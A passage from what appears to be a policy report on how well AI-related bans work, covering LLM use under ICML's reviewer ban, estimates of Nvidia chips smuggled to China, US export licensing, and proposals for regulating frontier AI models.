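The hidden phrases led the organisers to reject 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the ban. They are a poor measure of total use, though, because the test flagged only 2.9 percent of reviews from the group allowed to use LLMs, where nearly everyone who answered the survey said they had used one. A government inspector who relied on a test like this would conclude that almost everyone was obeying a ban.

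The last row is the only randomised comparison, and it shows the smallest effect. The other two rows also include the roughly half of reviewers who had asked for a particular rule, so people who dislike AI were more likely to be under the ban. The classifier may also have counted text altered by AI built into ordinary spelling checkers, which the ban did not cover. The survey estimate is probably too low, since the survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had caught, and fewer than a tenth of reviewers answered.

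Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload and uncertainty about what was allowed. Under the limited-use rule, 36.5 percent admitted doing something it explicitly forbade, so the total ban produced fewer violations as well as less use. Among non-users who explained why they avoided LLMs, 62 percent cited compliance, the most common reason. A ban can therefore change what most people do even if many others break it.

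According to *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30 percent of paid online workers in an experiment used an LLM to summarise texts when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

### How much leakage to expect from one authority

In the ICML trial, one set of organisers wrote the ban, reminded reviewers of it on every paper and could reject the papers of anyone who broke it. No court suspended the rule and no second body contradicted it, yet more than a fifth of the reviewers who answered the survey admitted breaking it. Use of banned models under divided authority has to be compared with this kind of baseline. If a survey found that 25 percent of staff at agencies with conflicting rules still used a banned model, nearly all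 of those users might have done the same under one clear rule.

Choosing the right baseline is difficult because estimates of AI use under ICML's ban are 1.5, 22.5 or about 52 percent, depending on the measure. If one agency's network logs were compared with another's survey, any difference could come from the measures themselves. ICML's reviewers were also volunteers working on their own computers, whereas an agency can block websites and discipline staff. Its baseline for use on official devices may therefore be lower, although a block does not cover employees' personal phones.

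The surveys also count people, so someone who breaks a rule once counts as much as someone who breaks it every day. To assess harms that grow with total use, investigators would also need the number of prompts or the amount of data.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare staff who face conflicting rules on an AI model with staff who face one clear rule. ICML's organisers avoided conflicting rules by giving each reviewer a single rule for all their papers. The freelancer study covered policies from different clients, but it measured how workers interpreted each policy, not what they did when two policies conflicted.

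A large department or a group of public universities could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning whole offices to one of four conditions, all concerning the same harmless chatbot.

| Condition | What staff are told |
|---|---|
| Clear ban | The head of the office forbids the chatbot |
| Repeated ban | The head and a second authority both forbid it |
| Conflict | The head forbids it and the second authority recommends it |
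| Vague rule | The head discourages it without saying whether staff may use it |

Comparing the conflict with the repeated ban would isolate the effect of disagreement, since both involve two authorities. Comparing the repeated ban with the clear ban would show whether a second authority matters when it agrees with the first. Comparing the conflict with the vague rule would show whether conflict does more damage than ordinary confusion.

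The head's ban would have to bind staff regardless of what the second authority recommended, because any use the second authority could permit would be lawful. Researchers would need to count visits in network logs, ask the chatbot's supplier for totals by office, and run an anonymous survey to pick up use on personal phones.

Suppose 22.5 percent of staff break a clear ban and 30 percent break one when authorities conflict. If staff behaved independently, a study would need about 540 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. But colleagues copy one another. With 50 staff in each office and a modest correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the study would need about 1,850 people, or 37 offices, in each condition. Four conditions would need roughly 7,400 staff, which is feasible for a large department but not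 for a typical agency survey.

In this design, people may take the ban on a harmless chatbot less seriously than they would a security order. Comparing contractors' staff could be a more realistic test and would not require an experiment. Some staff work only for the Pentagon, which bans DeepSeek's models, while others also work for civilian agencies that have no such ban. If the second group used DeepSeek more often on Pentagon work, conflicting rules would be a likely cause. But employers do not assign clients at random, and staff who already have DeepSeek open for one client may use it for another out of habit, even if they understand both rules.

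## Estimates and official records of chips reaching forbidden buyers

AI chips are easier to track than the use of AI models, because somebody has to make, sell, ship and install each chip. An employee who uses a banned chatbot on a personal phone leaves almost no record. Analysts have estimated how many American chips reach China against US rules, but nobody appears to have a comparable figure for any AI model. BIS controls exports of both chips and models, and many of the same officials argue over them.

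### Who decides whether a chip may be sold

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export its most capable AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy such chips and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Sellers apply to the Commerce Department, but *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) gave the departments of Defense, State and Energy the right to review any application. Congress wrote in 2018 that licensing should stay consistent with that order, according to the U.S. Code.

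| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Commerce | 9 |
| Review | The Pentagon, State and Energy each recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Heads of the departments, by majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal |
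| Appeal to the President | The President | No limit given |

The days add up to 90, the order's limit for settling an application or sending it to the President. The count excludes time Commerce spends waiting for certain things, such as missing information or a foreign government's assurances.

One department's objection does not block a licence, although this looks like an all-must-permit rule. If the Pentagon alone opposes a sale, the chair of the Operating Committee can still approve it, and BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* confirms that the decision is final unless an agency appeals within five days. A Senate-confirmed official has to sign that appeal, and the Secretary of Defense has to sign the next one. If the other departments outvoted the Pentagon both times, its objection would have delayed the sale by up to 51 days, and only the President could then uphold it. Few chip sales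 justify that much of a cabinet secretary's attention. A department that misses the 30-day deadline counts as having no objection, so one with too few reviewers to meet it consents by default.

Reviewers may also know less than Commerce does. GAO found that BIS's data systems did not give them easy access to all the relevant information about the parties to a sale, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The process is also closed to outsiders, which keeps researchers from counting how often Commerce overrules the Pentagon. A former chair of the Operating Committee acknowledged, in an article published by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, that the closed process can frustrate companies.

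The procedure begins only if a sale needs a licence, and Commerce writes the regulations that determine which sales do. If Commerce decides that a product or buyer needs no licence, the other departments have no application to oppose, so Commerce alone can allow the sales unless the President intervenes.

### Estimating an illegal trade

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, though it said the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its analysts extrapolated from cases reported in the press using a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates a total many times with random values for the uncertain inputs to show the spread of results. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips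 on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The newest full estimate is *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of one H100 chip, because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. It estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

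Epoch compared its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Year covered | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

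Epoch estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips reported missing in indictments and news investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a central figure of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added chips that buyers obtained without a seller. This gave 700,000. Both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging them put the combined median close to the higher figure.

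The estimates agree partly because they share inputs. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its Chinese-side calculation from CNAS, including the assumption that a seller moves between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. An error in that range would affect all three estimates.

### One estimate worked through

The alleged diversions listed in Epoch's model add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up 252,000 of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

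Epoch assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints are about 106,000 and 55,500 chips. Another 30,000 from smaller cases brings the total to roughly 191,000. Epoch also assumed that reports are about 80 percent accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000, and that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public. Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives 612,000, fairly close to the 530,000 from the full simulation.

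| Change to one input | Total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 612,000 |
| 10% of diversion becomes public | 1,530,000 |
| 60% becomes public | 255,000 |
| 80% becomes public | 191,000 |
| No missing Megaspeed chips reached China | 434,000 |
| All of them did | 790,000 |
| Only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that the indictment explicitly places in China | 366,000 |
| Reports are 61% accurate | 467,000 |
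| Reports are 94% accurate | 719,000 |

The share of smuggling that becomes public affects the estimate far more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch gives the upper end of the range for this share as 80 percent in its main text and 60 percent in a note, a difference that changes the low end of the estimate by about 64,000.

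Dividing the detected total by a single detection rate also assumes that large and small schemes are equally easy to find. If investigators have found every scheme the size of Supermicro's or Megaspeed's and missed three quarters of the smaller ones, the estimate falls to about 225,000. Epoch's lower bound allows for something like this. But if other schemes of that size are still hidden, the true total could be well above a million.

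### Customs records and testimony

Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on journalists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of Epoch's central estimate, which is plausible for one route among several. Two countries' figures for the same trade can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when one country does not count goods that only pass through its ports.

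C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), he could not or would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, though they asked repeatedly. Four years after the controls began, there is still no official count of the chips that have reached forbidden buyers.

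### Too few enforcers, or one unwilling department

BIS is small compared with the trade it polices. CNAS put its 2025 budget at $191 million, of which $55 million was for enforcement. The alleged value of the Supermicro diversion was 45 times the enforcement budget. That budget had fallen in real terms even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new chip rules had given the bureau much more to do. In early 2025, one BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The White House asked for $313 million for BIS for 2026, a 64 percent increase. CNAS thought the money would probably pay for itself, since several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million.

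Export Compliance Daily (2025) also described staff turnover disrupting the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, found that the government was raising penalties while its training and outreach for exporters had slowed. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported protests from both parties against proposed cuts to the bureau's budget.

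A shortage of inspectors can explain why some schemes went unnoticed, but it is a poorer explanation when officials had evidence and did not act on it. Former Commerce officials alleged such inaction in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). According to Curi and Caputo's *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over his department's inaction on a suspected diversion involving Megaspeed. The same reporters wrote in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (2026) that President Trump had approved new chip curbs three times while Lutnick held them up. The administration disputes this, according to Raw Story's *Trump's cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026).

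Bessent placed the responsibility on the Commerce Department, saying "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). If the reports are accurate, this delay came from concentrated authority. Commerce controlled the drafting of the rules, so its head could stop a restriction that the President and other cabinet members wanted, and could decide when to impose it.

Commerce then lost control of the drafting. On 15 November BIS announced a rule on remote access to chips that was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule followed within days of the drafting moving to other offices, although Congress had not changed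 the law or hired anyone. This is close to a test that could separate the effect of who decides from the effect of resources, but the Megaspeed affair had become a public scandal that same week and might have forced Commerce to act anyway.

Authority to refuse a buyer is also divided among sellers. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers, McGuire wrote. One seller's refusal does little when others can supply the buyer, and this would be true even under a single regulator.

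### Rules that changed direction

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules. China had imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, by April 2025, when Commerce began requiring a licence for it. Commerce lifted the restriction in July. While it was in force, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch used. Epoch thought that the restriction had made smuggling more attractive and that lifting it seemed at first to reduce demand for illegal chips.

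The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, so a legal sale needed the consent of both governments. Epoch could not tell whether illegal sales recovered as a result. If they did, the cause would be China's restriction, since the US had loosened its own rule.

The H200, a much more powerful chip, went through a similar reversal. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. One company in the case, Hao Global, had already admitted its part, and Epoch's list includes 1,776 H100s based on its plea deal.

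The government can legally prosecute people for shipping chips without a licence while deciding to grant more licences, but jurors and sellers may take a ban less seriously when the government is relaxing it. Commerce kept the licence requirement. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department's rule of 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption that it would refuse H200-class exports with case-by-case review, under conditions that include testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers by March.

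These changes also make leakage figures harder to interpret. When Commerce licenses a product it used to refuse, leakage falls even if enforcement is no better, because some of the same chips now arrive legally. Banning a product raises leakage even if fewer chips arrive overall.

Commerce created a different kind of confusion in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Exporters then had to work out whether they still needed a licence to sell to Chinese-owned companies in, for example, Malaysia. BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that they did, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements that had been in place since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese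 Firms* reported that the administration had "left the door open" during that year, and that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped to such companies as a result.

Under BIS's interpretation, unlicensed sales to those companies were violations throughout, but an exporter who read the May 2025 announcement differently may have thought they were legal. Only one agency was involved, so the problem was an unclear rule, not a conflict between authorities, though both leave sellers unsure whether a sale is legal.

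### Allies and chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the United States also restricted the machines that factories use to make advanced chips. The restriction could have only a limited effect on its own because two of the most important suppliers, ASML and Tokyo Electron, are Dutch and Japanese. Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September 2023. For nine to eleven months, Chinese factories could still order from these suppliers some types of equipment that American firms could no longer sell them. In effect, a sale needed permission from only one supplier country, at least for machines that more than one country makes.

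Chinese buyers used the time before the Dutch rule took force to buy more machines from ASML. China's share of the company's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. The share stayed high after the rule took force, reaching 49 percent in the first quarter of 2024.

The rise in China's share of ASML's sales is good evidence that Chinese factories bought heavily while they could. It is much weaker evidence of leakage, since the sales were legal under Dutch law. The Dutch government allowed some deliveries to continue until the end of 2023, and ASML attributed much of the increase to older orders for less advanced machines, which the new controls did not cover. Company-wide sales shares combine restricted and unrestricted models, so measuring the effect of Dutch alignment with US controls would require comparing Chinese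 purchases of the newly restricted models with purchases of unrestricted ones, before and after September 2023.

The United States has since relied less on allies' consent. In December 2024, BIS claimed licensing power over more goods made abroad, including chipmaking tools, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Fewer governments now have to agree, but American officials still need cooperation in the countries where the goods are.

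In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and Malaysian ministers set up a task force, Fortune (2025) reported. Three months later the Malaysian government was checking reports that a Chinese company was building AI models on Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres, according to Fortune. Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers, CNAS noted. Both governments were helping to enforce an American restriction, and each had its own industry and relationship with China to consider.

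### Using chips without importing them

The Malaysian reports concerned remote use of chips, which the rules mostly allowed. Epoch wrote in April 2026 that Chinese customers could generally use chips in other countries over the internet, subject to checks on their identity and activities. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes this use, though remote use may have given China more computing power than smuggling did. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributed most of it to domestic chipmakers and remote access. Better inspections could not have stopped legal remote use, which resulted from a gap in the law.

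The rule BIS released in November took effect on the 19th. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the shipper knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one service over several sites.

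BIS attached the licence to the chips instead of declaring their remote use an export, which avoided the question that made the June order on two Claude models legally doubtful. This makes the rule weaker against data centres that already have their chips. Those serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat may do little to deter an operator that needs no more American chips.

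The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Stan noted that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt. McGuire called the rule a positive step but said US controls still do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Congress is considering stricter chip bills.

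In the same rule, BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. If BIS is right, some of the past remote use that Epoch excluded as generally lawful would count as leakage.

### What the causes add up to

Epoch's estimate of smuggling tripled in computing power between 2024 and 2025 but rose by about two thirds in number of chips, because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newest chips. In 2025 Commerce also banned and then unbanned the H20, stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and lost experienced staff. With two annual figures and several causes changing in the same year, nobody can calculate how much of the increase came from divided authority. The range for 2025 alone, from 189,000 to almost 1.3 million, is wide enough to hide the effect of any one cause.

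The records do support ranking the causes of particular episodes. Remote use was legal because of a gap in the law. ASML made extra sales because governments acted at different times. If the press accounts are right, the November rule was delayed because a department did not want to use a power it held alone. BIS's small budget probably made the large undetected schemes possible, although this is inferred from the budget's size, not from any case in which more inspectors found more chips.

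### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the restrictions can point to the gap in computing power. According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it makes itself, while the United States has received 72 percent. Epoch also expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks advanced memory chips, which US rules also restrict. Even if the estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is right, that is about 3 percent of the world's stock.

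Critics can cite the same number. Epoch calculated that smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's computing power, giving it about 50% more than it would have without them. Epoch also compared the smuggled total to the computing power that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. CNAS judged that smuggling on the scale it estimated significantly undermines the controls. Despite the gap in chips, the UK's AI Security Institute put open models only months behind the leading systems in cyber capability.

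The two sides often have different aims. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training and serving as many large models as American ones, the harm grows with the number of chips that get through, and a control that stops most of them has mostly worked. But almost any of the estimates would mean failure if the aim is to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, because a few thousand may be enough for many uses.

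Both sides also need to know what China would have bought without controls, which customs records can't show. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, in little more than a year, so they would probably have bought far more of the best chips than smugglers have supplied. But some of Huawei's investment in its own chips is presumably a response to the controls, and China will benefit from that investment later.

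### From chips to models

A leakage rate for chips is a poor guide to the security of model weights. If inspectors stopped nine in ten illegal chip shipments of equal size, buyers would get a tenth of the chips. But a buyer needs only one copy of a model's weights, and if security staff had a 0.9 probability of stopping each of ten independent attempts to copy them, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 0.65. A stolen copy would leave no missing shipment in the trade statistics and perhaps no price to report, so the methods that produced the 660,000 figure would not detect it.

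Hosted models are more like rented chips, since the operator can cut customers off. The November rule may be easier to follow than the June order was, because a data centre has to know where its large corporate customers are headquartered, while Anthropic had to know the nationality of each person using its models.

The evidence about officials and sellers applies to AI models better than the estimates of chip quantities do. A secretary who controls the drafting of a rule can delay one on models as easily as one on chips, and a year of unclear guidance would leave an AI developer as uncertain as it left chip exporters. In the Megaspeed case, a buyer refused by one seller turned to others, and the same could happen with any open-weight model that several cloud companies host.

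Chip controls also affect what people can do with a copied model. One server may be enough to run it for a small team, but serving millions of users takes many more chips, so a shortage limits large-scale use.

The Diffusion Rule would have created export controls on the weights of some advanced models, with their own entry in BIS's list of controlled items. The government never enforced it, and the November rule removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster. Researchers therefore have no licence applications, refusals or prosecutions under it to compare with the record on chips.

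## What the evidence implies for controls on computing power, models and capabilities

The bans, export orders and audits of recent years tended to fail at the same few points, so officials drafting new controls on AI can check each proposal against those points before it becomes law.

### Questions for a drafter

Any control has to cover something that an outsider can observe. Governors who restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025 did not restrict the same model running on American servers, and GSA's search tool missed banned products when a part number changed. Where no known record would reveal a breach, the law has to require someone to keep one.

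Drafters also have to decide who can permit an exception and who can block one. Adding a body loosens a control if any one body can approve an exception, and tightens it if all must agree. A bill that gives "relevant agencies" a role without choosing between these rules leaves it unclear whether involving more agencies will loosen or tighten the control.

Someone needs to keep a register of exceptions to restrictions on AI models. Outsiders still can't tell whether the NSA breached the Pentagon's ban by using Mythos, partly because they don't know whether it had a waiver. Judges and congressional committees could check for a waiver if the register were open to them.

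Enforcement may fall on a chip maker, a cloud provider, a developer or every user. Only Anthropic had to comply with the June export order, whereas every agency had to comply with the ban on Claude.

Courts, states and allies may disagree with a control, so its drafter should decide what stays in force during a dispute. Otherwise a developer may win in one court and lose in another, as Anthropic did.

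| Question | Limits on computing power | Limits on named models | Limits on measured capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Chips, or the number of operations in a training run | One model, or everything from one developer | Any model that passes a threshold on a test |
| Can an outsider observe it? | Chips, fairly well; training runs, only from the operator's records | A hosted model, yes; a renamed copy, rarely | Only with access to the model |
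| Who decides in the US today? | Commerce, after other departments review applications | Each agency for itself; Commerce for foreign users | Mostly the developer, under voluntary agreements |
| Who lists the exceptions? | Commerce, in closed files | Each agency separately | Nobody |
| Where does enforcement happen? | Chip maker, exporter or cloud provider | Developer if it hosts the model, otherwise every user | Developer |
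| What does disagreement look like? | A buyer turns to an ally's supplier | A model is legal at one agency and banned at the next | Two testers score the same model differently |

Computing power is the easiest of the three to observe but the least closely tied to harm. The same chips can run shopping recommendations or train a cyber model, and a developer can make a model much stronger after its main training run without using many more chips. Limits on capability target the danger directly, but they depend on access that developers now grant voluntarily. A rule that names a specific model is clear at first but becomes unclear when the next version comes out.

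### The chip bills in Congress

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would let Commerce control foreigners' use of restricted technology over a network. The November rule on data centres did this only indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips. Commerce could then act against an operator that already has all the chips it needs, and perhaps against data centres inside the United States, whose chips never cross a border.

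The Act would also affect models if its final definition were broad enough to include hosted ones. The main legal objection to the June order, that remote use is not an export, would then mostly disappear, and one department would have a firmer legal basis for cutting off foreign users of any American model. Members of Congress who think of the bill as chip policy may not want that. The Act also would not force an unwilling Commerce Secretary to use the power.

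A size threshold creates a different problem, because nobody may see how much computing power a customer uses in total. The November rule applies above roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's frontier-model law. A customer who rented the same amount from each of 20 unrelated operators could in principle finish in about six months, though it is hard to train one model across distant sites. Each operator would see only a modest customer, and only an agency with all 20 operators' records would see the whole run.

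Amodei also supports three chip bills, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists under the annual defence bill. The descriptions here follow the bills as introduced, and Congress may still change the bills.

The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. With that, an inspector could have looked for Megaspeed's missing chips without relying on Megaspeed. But inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it remotely.

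The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. But Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval, because the President can veto the resolution, so the Act's main effects would probably be delay and publicity.

The MATCH Act would press allies that make chipmaking tools to adopt American limits, and would extend American controls to them if they didn't. Such a law might have shortened the nine to eleven months in which Chinese factories could still buy from ASML and Tokyo Electron. But it would reduce the goodwill American officials need when they ask the same governments for inspections.

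### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, was the most detailed of the autumn's proposals. It outlined a federal law under which companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, government agencies or testers they license would examine it, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

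The plan is strongest on observation, because the evaluators could see what a company does before release, which no inspector general or customs officer can. It is less certain that anyone else could check their work. The independent evaluator METR had access to internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could accelerate other developers. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a regulator. A law could require evaluators to report in full to an agency that keeps the material secret.

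The plan gives less detail on who can permit and who can block. Amodei wrote of a "qualified agency" that could lengthen the wait substantially, and asked for a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking decisions, an understandable request given that his company once had 90 minutes to respond to Commerce. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agreed that the government should have the power to block but thought the current science of risk assessment made contested judgment calls unavoidable. If so, a court reviewing a blocking decision would have little firm basis for either overruling or upholding the agency.

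Lifland, of the research group AI Futures Project, prefers a cap on the computing power that laboratories spend on AI research. An enforcer could apply the cap by measuring computing use, without judging whether a model is dangerous. But the laboratory would do the measuring, and it could label a research run as work for customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power, so at least one laboratory already has such figures. An enforcer would still need evaluators inside the laboratory to check the labels.

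### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they have a single model family, but that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" in businesses (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

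A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A hypothetical team of evaluators costing $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue at one that earns $20 million. Congress could spare small companies by covering only the largest developers, as California does with its heaviest duties. That would exempt the small downloadable models that, as VandeHei and Allen noted, worry safety advocates because people can customise them and strip out their safeguards. But the government would struggle to enforce rules against everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model, so the exemption may reduce safety less than it seems. The loss would be greater if a company just below the threshold trained a dangerous model from scratch.

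Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability would not require a waiver office, list or inspector. But it divides authority more than the other options, since every court can judge the same model separately, and it applies only after someone has been harmed. It suits a chatbot that gives bad financial advice much better than it suits stolen weights, which no payment can retrieve. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would not shield a company from liability merely because it followed the rules.

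Sacks also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". If he is right about the size of the danger, even a well-organised approval system would do more harm than good, and evidence about enforcement cannot show whether he is.

For now the laboratories regulate themselves. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and two months later VandeHei and Allen saw no new laws and no real enforcement.

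### Limits on capability and the choice of yardstick

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their condition that laboratories demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each limit. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, read this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His reading is too harsh if someone other than the laboratory judges the safeguards, but otherwise about right.

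The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). To measure it, a tester gives the model unseen text and records the probability p that the model assigned to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would score 8. A lower score means a better model, so a limit would be a floor that laboratories agree not to go below until they have new safeguards.

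Enforcing a minimum perplexity would require laboratories to measure it the same way. Suppose two laboratories' models predict equally well, with a loss of 2.4 per word, but the first laboratory divides the text into 1.2 tokens per word and the second into 1.5. Their losses per token are then 2.0 and 1.6, and their perplexities 7.4 and 5.0. A minimum of 6 would stop the second laboratory but not the first. Measuring the loss per character on one agreed text would fix this, but somebody would have to choose the text and keep it secret.

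Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that loss does not measure. Pretraining loss would presumably also fail to distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they are versions of one model, although Anthropic released only Fable to the public.

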